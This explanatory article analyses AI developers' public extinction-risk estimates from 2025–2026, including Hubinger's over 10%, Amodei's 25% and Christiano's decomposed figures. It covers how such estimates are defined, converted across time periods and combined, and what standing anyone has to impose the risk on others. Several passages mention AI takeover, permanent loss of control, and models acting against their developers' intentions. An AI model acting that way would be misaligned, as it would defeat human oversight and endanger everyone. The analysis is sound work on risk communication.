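# Extinction-risk probabilities stated by AI developers: whether they can be believed or checked, and who may accept the risk for others

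## The figures and what accepting them means

Some of the people who build the most capable AI models have publicly estimated the probability that the technology will kill everyone or cause some other disaster on that scale. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and their online circle and reached the general press in 2023. Speakers often don't define "doom". Some mean extinction, the death of all humans or of so many that the species cannot recover. Others mean existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control to AI. People disagree about whether to believe these estimates and about who, if anyone, may accept such a risk for people who never agreed to it.

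### September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and only about the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His argument was narrower than that phrase suggests, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, without calling it fake, and said that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

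Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied in public. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to human goals and values.) Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his posts at length. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

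Much of the coverage passed quickly over two remarks that Hubinger made about the 10% figure. First, he said that the risk from present models is low, citing Anthropic's latest risk report. He worries instead about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He said this was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Second, he gave Anthropic credit for effort but said that it had no plan so far for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The 10% therefore mainly concerns a system that nobody has yet built, rather than Claude as people use it today. As GDN Online noted, Hubinger did not explain how that system would kill everyone.

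Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). Colleagues mostly backed it. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put no number on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* (CBS News). He then told CNN that he agreed with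 Coxon much more than he disagreed.

### Who has said what

AI researchers were stating such odds before Hubinger gave his. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the public discovering that they do this routinely, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, had for some time been giving 10% to 20%. Hinton speaks from outside the companies, and the best-known figure from inside one is Amodei's 25%, which he gave on stage in September 2025 when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). He first said "I really hate that term," according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, and he put the other 75% on things going "really, really well". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* quotes the full sentence containing the number.

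Elon Musk's figure is harder to establish. News reports usually give it as "as high as 20%". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives a range of 10% to 20%, which it attributes second-hand to a 2024 summit in Saudi Arabia. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, declined to go beyond "not zero" when Royle (2026) asked her for *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) covers an interview, given days before Coxon resigned, in which OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a grave warning but no figure.

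| Speaker and role at the time | Words | Date | Setting | Whose view | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Alignment Science lead, Anthropic | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | 8 September 2026 | Post on X, in reply to Coxon | Personal, and he says so | Fox LA |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | 17 September 2025 | On stage, Axios AI+ DC Summit | Personal ("I think") | TechRadar |
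| Elon Musk, chief executive, xAI | "10-20% chance AI goes bad" | 2024 | Summit in Saudi Arabia | Personal | Future of Life Institute, second-hand |
| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | "It's not zero"; anything beyond that is "just me guessing" | August 2026 | Interview with *Fortune* | Personal | Royle |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive, Google | No number; "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | Personal | Axios |
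| Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | No number; coming models will be "sobering for everybody" | 2 September 2026 | Interview at the G20 innovation summit | Personal | Axios |

The speakers are all giving their own opinions, though a chief executive's opinion, given on a stage, is hard to separate from the company's. No company appears to have adopted a probability of extinction as its own. This is hard to prove, but the places where one would expect to find such a figure do not contain it. The Future of Life Institute collected what the leading American and Chinese developers and their leaders had said about extreme risk up to November 2025, and the only odds of catastrophe in the collection are Musk's. OpenAI's corporate statement from that month treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" but gives no probability. xAI as a company publishes nothing on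 the subject. At Meta, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed worries about existential risk as "complete B.S."

Anthropic comes closest to giving an official estimate, but it describes the risk in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the company's deployed models as of summer 2025. It rated the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger was one of the internal reviewers. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that in August 2026 the company rated as low the risk that highly capable AI could do research and development on its own with catastrophic results, but was less confident of this than before. These ratings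 don't contradict Hubinger, because the risk from today's models can be low even if the risk from their successors is large. But the company has given no number of its own for those successors. By paddo's account, when CBS asked Anthropic about the September posts, the official reply was about the strength of its safeguards.

The closest thing to a joint position is an earlier one-sentence statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023 for people in the field to sign. Signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement gives no probability, which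 is probably part of why so many people could agree to it. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% can both consider it a global priority. The signatures are good evidence that the heads of three leading developers took the possibility of extinction seriously in 2023, but no evidence for a probability of 10% over one of 2%.

### Credence and frequency

What kind of number is Hubinger's 10%? Probabilities in ordinary life come in two sorts, and the difference matters a good deal here.

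A frequency comes from counting. If a commuter's train ran late on 12 of the last 100 mornings, the frequency of lateness is 12%, and anyone with the same log will get the same answer. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A woman waiting to hear whether she got a job might put her chances at 60%. The decision will be made only once, so there is no log of identical interviews to count, and her sister, who knows all the same facts, can say 40% without having miscounted.

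Every percentage in the table is a credence, because there is no record of how many civilisations survived building superintelligence. That does not make the numbers arbitrary. The woman can still reason about her 60% (four people on the shortlist, a warm interviewer, a weak answer on budgets), and credences have to obey the rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of outcomes which exclude one another and together cover every possibility must add up to 100%. Amodei's two numbers do, but taken literally they leave no probability for a middling future. He was probably speaking in round quarters, in which case the difference between his 25% and, say, 20% or 30% should not be given much weight. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is looser still, since it is a floor consistent with 11% or with 60%, though some headlines printed it as a flat 10%.

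This also helps explain Ibrahim's answer. "Not zero" is consistent with both one in a million and 25%, so it doesn't imply that she thinks the risk is low or is less alarmed than Amodei. She refused to turn a belief into a figure when she had nothing to count ("that's the engineer in me", she told Royle). The others in the table have nothing to count either, but they were willing to give a number. There is a case for doing so, because even a rough number, unlike "not zero", lets a listener distinguish a risk that justifies some research funding from one that justifies stopping now.

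People who want to play the figures down often say that they are only credences. Axios makes a milder version of this point, saying that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It then imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing's figure would also be a credence. Air safety can usually be measured over millions of flights, but an aircraft that has never flown has no crash record, so the figure would be an engineer's judgement about a new design. Hardly anyone would volunteer for the first flight even so. We therefore shouldn't ignore a probability because it is a credence, but we do have reason to ask how the speaker arrived at it and whether people who had thought about it separately would arrive at a similar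 figure.

### Two senses of "accept"

Much of the argument that followed Hubinger's post confused accepting a figure, which means believing it, with accepting a risk, which means agreeing to bear it or to let others bear it.

A person can accept a risk figure as accurate without accepting the risk, and vice versa. Suppose a surgeon tells two patients, Ana and Ben, that a spinal operation kills one patient in twenty. Ana believes the surgeon and decides to live with the pain. Ben thinks the true figure must be far smaller and signs the consent form. He has accepted the risk, whatever its true size, without believing the figure.

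Coxon and Hubinger roughly agree about the danger, but Coxon left the industry over it and Hubinger went on working at Anthropic. Amodei's position is like Hubinger's. He endorsed most of what Coxon had said, but wrote in his essay that a slower pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes from this that the disagreement "was never about the danger" and was always about who is in control. That goes too far, because Coxon and Amodei could easily share a p(doom) for the present course and still disagree about how much of the danger a slower pace would remove, which is a dispute about facts. It is true, though, that agreement on the number did not settle what to do about it.

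Musk has accepted the risk more or less without a figure. In July 2025, after his company xAI had released its Grok 4 model, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, Axios reported. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, since "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He could have said the same whether his p(doom) was 2% or 20%, and he was accepting the risk only for himself.

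Deciding whether to believe a figure doesn't settle who may accept the risk. Someone who thinks Hubinger's 10% is a hundred times too high still believes there is one chance in a thousand that everybody dies, and still has to say who may take that chance. Someone who fully believes the 10% needs a further premise about what people may do to one another before concluding either that developers must stop or that they may go on.

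### Risk imposition and standing

Ana and Ben were each deciding about their own body, but a man who stores crates of fireworks in the cellar of a terraced house also endangers the families on either side. Philosophers call this risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm. The man imposes the risk for as long as the crates are there, even if nothing ever catches fire. On the developers' own figures, building superintelligence without a way to align it would impose a risk on everyone alive.

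The obvious reply is the reasoning Coxon reported inside Anthropic, where people expect every other developer to behave irresponsibly and conclude that "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". If someone will build the technology anyway, it may be better for the most careful developer to do it. Whether that excuses the developer depends partly on facts about the other developers, and also on whether being careful gives it any right to decide for everyone else.

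Standing is the name for that right: the moral or political entitlement to decide a matter for others. A parent has it when a hospital needs consent to operate on a small child. The surgeon does not, although the surgeon knows the odds far better than the parent does. Knowing the size of a risk and being entitled to accept it for someone else are separate qualifications, and this is awkward for AI, where the people with the closest view of the systems are mostly on the payroll of the companies building them. (Legal standing is another matter again. It means the right to bring a case in court. A neighbour might have legal standing to sue over the fireworks and no entitlement to run the street.)

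Some developers have publicly questioned their own standing to accept this risk for others. Coxon's complaint was partly about this: he wrote that the last stretch towards superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Amodei had told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, as Quartz reported. In October 2025, Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The second condition concerns standing, because it would require developers to have the public's support even if every scientist agreed that the risk was small.

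## What a quoted figure refers to

Hubinger's "more than 10%" refers to a specific event (AI kills all humans) and period (the next decade). Amodei specified neither for his 25%, though news reports often set the two figures side by side. To compare two figures, a reader has to know what is supposed to happen, by when, and on what assumptions about how the rest of the world behaves. The reader also needs some idea of how much evidence each speaker has, because someone who knows almost nothing can give the same figure as someone who knows a great deal.

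### The event

Some people count the collapse of civilisation as "doom", along with extinction and loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The related term "x-risk" usually covers existential risk from any cause, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* the mathematician Gowers (2026) warns readers that he uses it only for extinction by AI.

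The title of Benthall (2026), *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes the words in brackets from Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who had backed Coxon. Benthall asks what outcomes could be similarly bad. It is also unclear what counts as caused by AI. If a terrorist designs a virus with an AI model's help and the virus kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and a forecaster has to decide whether to count those deaths as caused by AI.

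Two probabilities that Paul Christiano gave in 2023 differ because they refer to different outcomes. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI, meaning AI good enough to make human labour obsolete, at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years at 46%. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

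Christiano also published the components of both figures. His 46% consists of 22% for AI systems taking over, 9% for most people dying in some other way (a more destructive war, for example) and 15% for humanity ruining its prospects by other means, such as a permanent dystopia. His 20% consists of the same 9% plus 11% for takeovers in which most people die. He therefore gave 26% to a ruined future in which most people are still alive, more than he gave to most people dying. By "most" he meant more than half. A disaster with three billion survivors would count towards the 20%, so neither figure is a probability of extinction.

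He had written all this down because people had misread some figures he gave on a podcast, but it didn't help much. A few days later Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, reported his estimate for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. On the same day, another newspaper's headline put his estimate of "doom" at 50%. The headlines are compatible because they refer to different events, but few readers could have known that.

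In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models give a median probability of 6% that a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause will kill at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2050. Extinction by AI would be one such catastrophe, and an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. A forecaster who gives 6% for the catastrophe must therefore give 6% or less for extinction by the same date. The 6% doesn't limit the probability of losing control of AI, which could happen without anyone dying and which the institute asks about separately.

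Some figures refer to the chance that AI will kill one particular person. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a Google DeepMind researcher, how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. She said about 20%, "off the top of my head", according to If Anyone Builds It. Her figure for extinction could be much lower, since AI might kill her and a billion others without killing everyone.

### The period

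A figure without a time period is not very informative, because even a small yearly risk approaches certainty if it lasts long enough. At 1% a year, the total risk passes 50% after 69 years. In 2024, Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Stability AI, put the risk at 50% over "an undefined time period", which is consistent with almost any view of the risk in the next decade.

To compare figures with different periods, suppose that the risk is the same every year and call it h. The world gets through ten years only by getting through each one, so a 10% risk over ten years means that

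(1 − h)^10 = 0.9, and therefore h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%.

This is slightly more than a tenth of 10%, because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived the years before it. The same conversion works for other figures. Royle reports Hinton's 10% to 20% as a chance of extinction within three decades. Gowers mentions that in some circles, 30% within five years is not an extreme view.

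| Figure | Period | Constant yearly risk | Same yearly risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the floor of Hubinger's estimate) | 10 years | 1.05% | 27% |
| 10% to 20% (Hinton) | 30 years | 0.35% to 0.74% | 10% to 20% |
| 30% (the view Gowers mentions) | 5 years | 6.9% | 88% |

Hubinger's lowest figure implies a yearly risk about 1.4 to 3 times as high as Hinton's, although the two sound as if they agree, or as if Hinton were more pessimistic.

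Nobody really thinks the risk is constant, though. Hubinger called the danger from present models low and worried about superintelligence. If there were no risk for five years and the same risk in each of the next five, that yearly risk would be about 2.1%. The AI models' forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute also imply a yearly risk that changes over time. They are 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, or roughly 0.1% a year until 2030, 0.29% a year over the following two decades and 0.14% a year in the second half of the century. The constant rate is a way of comparing figures and shouldn't be taken as anyone's forecast for next year.

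Some figures cover a period that starts with an event rather than on a date. Christiano's ten years begin when somebody builds powerful AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Converting such a figure into a risk for the 2030s also requires a forecast of when the AI will arrive. A person could hold Christiano's 20% unchanged for twenty years while their estimate of the risk in the coming decade rose from tiny to nearly 20%, because they expected the AI to arrive soon by the end of that time.

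Reporters can also change the period by accident. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. The summary below the headline reports both men's statements correctly. The headline's 10% risk between September 2026 and the end of 2030 comes to about 2.4% a year, more than double the rate implied by 10% over a decade.

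### The condition

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build superintelligence, and a 25% chance of extinction if someone does. If there is no other path to extinction by AI, the overall probability is 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%. The researcher could truthfully quote either 25% or 15%. Now suppose less capable AI would cause extinction in 5% of the cases in which nobody builds superintelligence. Those cases have a probability of 40%, so this adds 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%, and the overall probability becomes 17%.

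In September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. If that happens, he wrote, "most people could die", Axios reported. To calculate an overall risk, a reader would need three probabilities that Christiano didn't give: the chance that someone builds superintelligence without better alignment, the chance that people then lose control of it, and the chance that most people die as a result.

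It is often harder to work out what a speaker assumes about society's response. Two people, Ada and Ravi, might both put the risk of extinction at 40%. Ada thinks it is 40% whatever governments do. Ravi thinks it is 75% without a treaty to slow AI down and 5% with one, and he averages these to 40% because he thinks a treaty is as likely as not. Ravi therefore has a very strong reason to campaign for the treaty that Ada lacks.

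In a note on the If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares call a single p(doom) figure "defeatist". They would prefer several figures, each assuming a different response to the danger. Someone might give a high number because they think the world could prevent a disaster but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that listeners will think this person considers prevention impossible. If enough listeners make that mistake, they may give up on measures that would have worked.

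Christiano's figures show how much this assumption can matter. His 22% for takeover allowed for realistic efforts to prevent one. When a commenter pressed him, he put the chance at perhaps 50% if nobody made any effort at all, which implies that prevention removes more than half of the risk. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition, since a company that wants a product to work will do some safety research anyway. His doubt is fair and applies to most attempts to state the risk "without intervention", because a condition has to be specific enough for people to tell whether it has been met.

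Hubinger did not say what response he was assuming. Maxwell's report added the condition "without proper safeguards" when it gave the 10% as the chance of AI killing all humans. The condition is reassuring because it implies that proper safeguards would bring the risk below 10%. Hubinger may well believe that, but his post doesn't include the condition. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best and still had no plan for superintelligence, so his figure sounds more like an estimate that already accounts for everyone's efforts.

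For Amodei the evidence points in the other direction. In January 2026 he published an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as a warning of civilisation-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention". If the 25% he gave four months earlier also assumed no such intervention, his overall figure would be lower, since he presumably thinks there is some chance of one. If the 25% already allowed for that chance, the risk without intervention would be higher.

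### How Amodei's 25% became a figure for extinction

Retellings of Amodei's answer have changed the event more than the number. The technology site Windows Central reworded things going "really, really badly" as AI "dooming us all", and the web address of its article refers to a 25% chance that AI "threatens job losses". Other outlets chose wordings in between.

| Where | What the 25% is a chance of |
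|---|---|
| Amodei on stage, September 2025 | "things go really, really badly" |
| TechRadar | "a society-ending disaster" |
| Windows Central | AI "dooming us all" |
| Royle, August 2026 | the future "(i.e., our existence)" going "really, really badly" |
| Axios, September 2026 | "a catastrophic outcome" (given as 10% to 25%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, September 2026 | "human extinction within the next few decades" |

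Amodei's 25% is much more naturally read as covering other disasters as well as extinction. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", so if the 25% were for extinction alone, he would have left no room for a lasting dictatorship run with AI, or for a man-made pandemic that killed a billion people. If the 25% includes these, his probability of extinction is lower, by an amount he has not disclosed. The extinction reading has some support, because the interviewer had asked for his p(doom), which Axios explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and people usually answer the question they are asked. But Amodei dislikes the term and described the outcome in his own words. The Forecasting Research Institute links the words "the next few decades" to the Axios report, but that report gives no period.

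This matters because the institute used the figure to show how widely forecasts differ. It compared Amodei's 25% with the estimates of a panel of experts, who gave an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity, a probability of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If the institute's wording were right, Amodei would be giving extinction, a narrower event, at least twelve times the experts' probability. From his actual wording, we can't tell how large the gap is, because he may have been thinking of a broader event and a longer period. The institute made this mistake even though it worded its own question precisely.

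Small changes in wording can also change which event a probability refers to. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and then that he thought "it" was above 10%, presumably meaning the chance that it happens. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* makes "could" part of the event. Read strictly, the figure is then the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, and many countries have been able to destroy their neighbours for decades without doing it. Most readers probably understood the headline correctly, but a single percentage is poor at expressing the difference between what could happen and what is likely to happen.

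### Chance and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish the two. Lohn is a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. The paper begins with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three. Lohn asks how likely the next roll is to show a star.

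Three answers are reasonable, depending on what the player wants to know. The player is sure of only one star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two faces are known to be blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the chance of a star could be as high as 4/6. Lohn calls this figure Plausibility, meaning whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against an outcome. If the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, a third of which have stars, the probability is 1/3. Risk analysts call the chance involved in how the die lands aleatoric uncertainty, and the player's ignorance of the hidden faces epistemic uncertainty. If the player looks at every face, the epistemic uncertainty disappears and all three numbers become the same.

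The terms come from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Unlike ordinary probabilities, Belief in an outcome and Belief in its opposite needn't add up to 100%. Lohn illustrates this with a witness, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation gives the jury 80% Belief in his guilt but not 20% Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her word is no evidence either way.

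For AI, Lohn suggests that an expert give three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). The Belief in catastrophe is then C, and its Plausibility is 1 − N. The formula C / (C + N) gives an ordinary probability but leaves out ignorance.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
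| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The last two triplets both yield 25%. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to understand the situation completely and sees the outcome as a roll of a four-sided die with one fatal face. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has hardly any evidence, and what there is favors no catastrophe by three to one. When Amodei says 25%, a listener can't tell which expert he resembles. Hinton has been franker about his own range, telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios.

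The approach might also explain some disagreements. In an earlier study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried experts put it at 25%, 250 times as high. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. Lohn claims only that this is mathematically possible, and the arguments the groups gave suggest that they disagreed about both cases.

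What an expert leaves unsaid matters even more when somebody combines opinions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined figure depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence for it accumulates and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If the remainder is certainty that all will be well, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Dempster's rule discards the cases in which they contradict each other and rescales the others, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%. AI researchers tend to read the same papers, so they are far from independent. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging that gives a result between 4% and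 32%.

The formula works only for someone who has evidence in both directions, because any evidence of catastrophe, however faint, produces certainty if there is no evidence against it. For example, Lohn offers the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75] as a possible meaning of "25%" when a speaker uses the vocabulary of probability to express Belief. The formula converts that triplet to 0.25 / 0.25 = 100%.

Figures that express ignorance are also easy to misread. In the triplet with almost total ignorance, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%, which sounds alarming, but the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%. Both are high because nobody has ruled much out. Lohn thinks large Plausibility numbers may prompt more aggressive policy. Perhaps they would, but a minister who heard only the 99.7% figure would be badly misled.

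The three numbers are also no easier to get right than a single probability. Lohn concedes that they too are attempts to "quantify the unknowable" and may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice estimating. The argument for them is that they make communication clearer, and it seems sound. The main change it calls for in practice is small. Anyone who asks for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

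### Whether a decision needs a single number

A Bayesian, who represents every uncertainty by a single probability and revises it as evidence comes in, would reply that somebody eventually has to act. Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that removes a danger entirely, and the safeguard is worth its price only if the probability of the danger is above 5%. The government must either buy it or not. If it does, it is acting as if the probability is above 5%, whatever it says about its ignorance, so it might as well state a number and check that the number is consistent with its other decisions.

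Someone who treats Belief and Plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a probability would read the almost wholly ignorant expert's estimate as a risk between 0.1% and 99.7%. Lohn warns that this reading is not always valid, especially after combining experts who conflict. The lower limit is a reason not to pay for a safeguard, and the upper limit is a reason to pay for one. Always going by the lower limit would rule out safeguards against anything new, while always going by the upper limit would require a safeguard against every danger that nobody had disproved, including the danger that the safeguard itself would cause a disaster. Any sensible rule has to give some weight to the values in between, and a government that does this is behaving much as the Bayesian recommends.

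A government can often decide whether a risk is too high without settling on a single probability, because it only needs to know which side of a threshold the risk is on. In 2023 Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with an interviewer that his p(doom) was between 10% and 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It page that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the whole field of AI. Anyone who accepted both that threshold and Leike's range would conclude that the field should be shut down, and narrowing the range to a single figure such as 30% or 60% would not change that.

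Governments can also investigate before they decide, and then it matters a great deal whether a probability rests on knowledge or ignorance. The half-hidden die and an ordinary die with two visible stars both have a 1/3 probability of landing on a star. Examining the ordinary die again teaches the player nothing, but uncovering a hidden face on the other die changes the probability. If each hidden face independently has a 1/3 chance of being a star, finding a star raises the probability to 4/9 and finding a blank lowers it to 5/18. A player who can pay to look before betting should do so only if the die is half-hidden.

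As the example shows, a Bayesian can do this calculation despite this ignorance, by keeping a credence about each hidden face as well as one about the roll. But the final figure is inadequate when published alone, because it doesn't show how far new evidence could move it. Christiano gave some of this information about his own estimates in 2023. He warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new, and he told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures".

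## How the figures are obtained

Most developers gave their figures in a conversation or a post, without following any procedure, though Christiano wrote down the components of his and warned readers how rough they were. Researchers have tried more careful ways of asking people for a probability, and the answers have ranged from a fraction of one per cent to about 50%. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from who was asked and how the question was worded.

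### Interviews and posts

Amodei gave his 25% because an interviewer asked for it on stage, and Hubinger volunteered his figure in a reply to Coxon. Neither had to give his reasons or check the figure against his estimates for related events, and neither stood to gain from being accurate. Both also had to consider how listeners would react, since a low number can make an employee of an AI company seem complacent and a high one can make them seem to be advertising the product's power.

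The figures that circulate are also a selective sample, because they leave out people who decline to guess, as Ibrahim did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of advanced AI, has a typical list, with figures from less than 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. It puts Christiano's 46% for a ruined future a few lines above Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction. It warns that people define "doom" differently, but the list includes no definitions.

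Even so, academic work cites these answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) cites "about 10–25%" from interviews with industry leaders when discussing realistic values of p(doom). It also cites an estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In March 2026, they gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. An interview is a reasonable way to learn whether a chief executive takes the possibility seriously, but it can't show whether the executive would still say 25% after a day's work on the question.

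### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and paid those who took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent got one of three versions, chosen at random, of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

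| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of the researchers gave very high answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes 14.4% as the researchers' average for extinction, but that figure comes from only one version of the question and also covers disempowerment.

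The answers in the table are also logically inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more probable by this route than by all routes combined. Yet the mean answer was 3.2 points higher among researchers who were asked the narrower question. The difference is about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance in how researchers were assigned to the questions is unlikely to explain it, and the 2022 survey produced the same pattern. Presumably, naming a specific way for things to go wrong makes the disaster easier to imagine.

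Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers collectively gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues take such effects as evidence that even the combined answer isn't an accurate guide.

Critics have mostly attacked the sample, arguing that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. The best evidence against this bias is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

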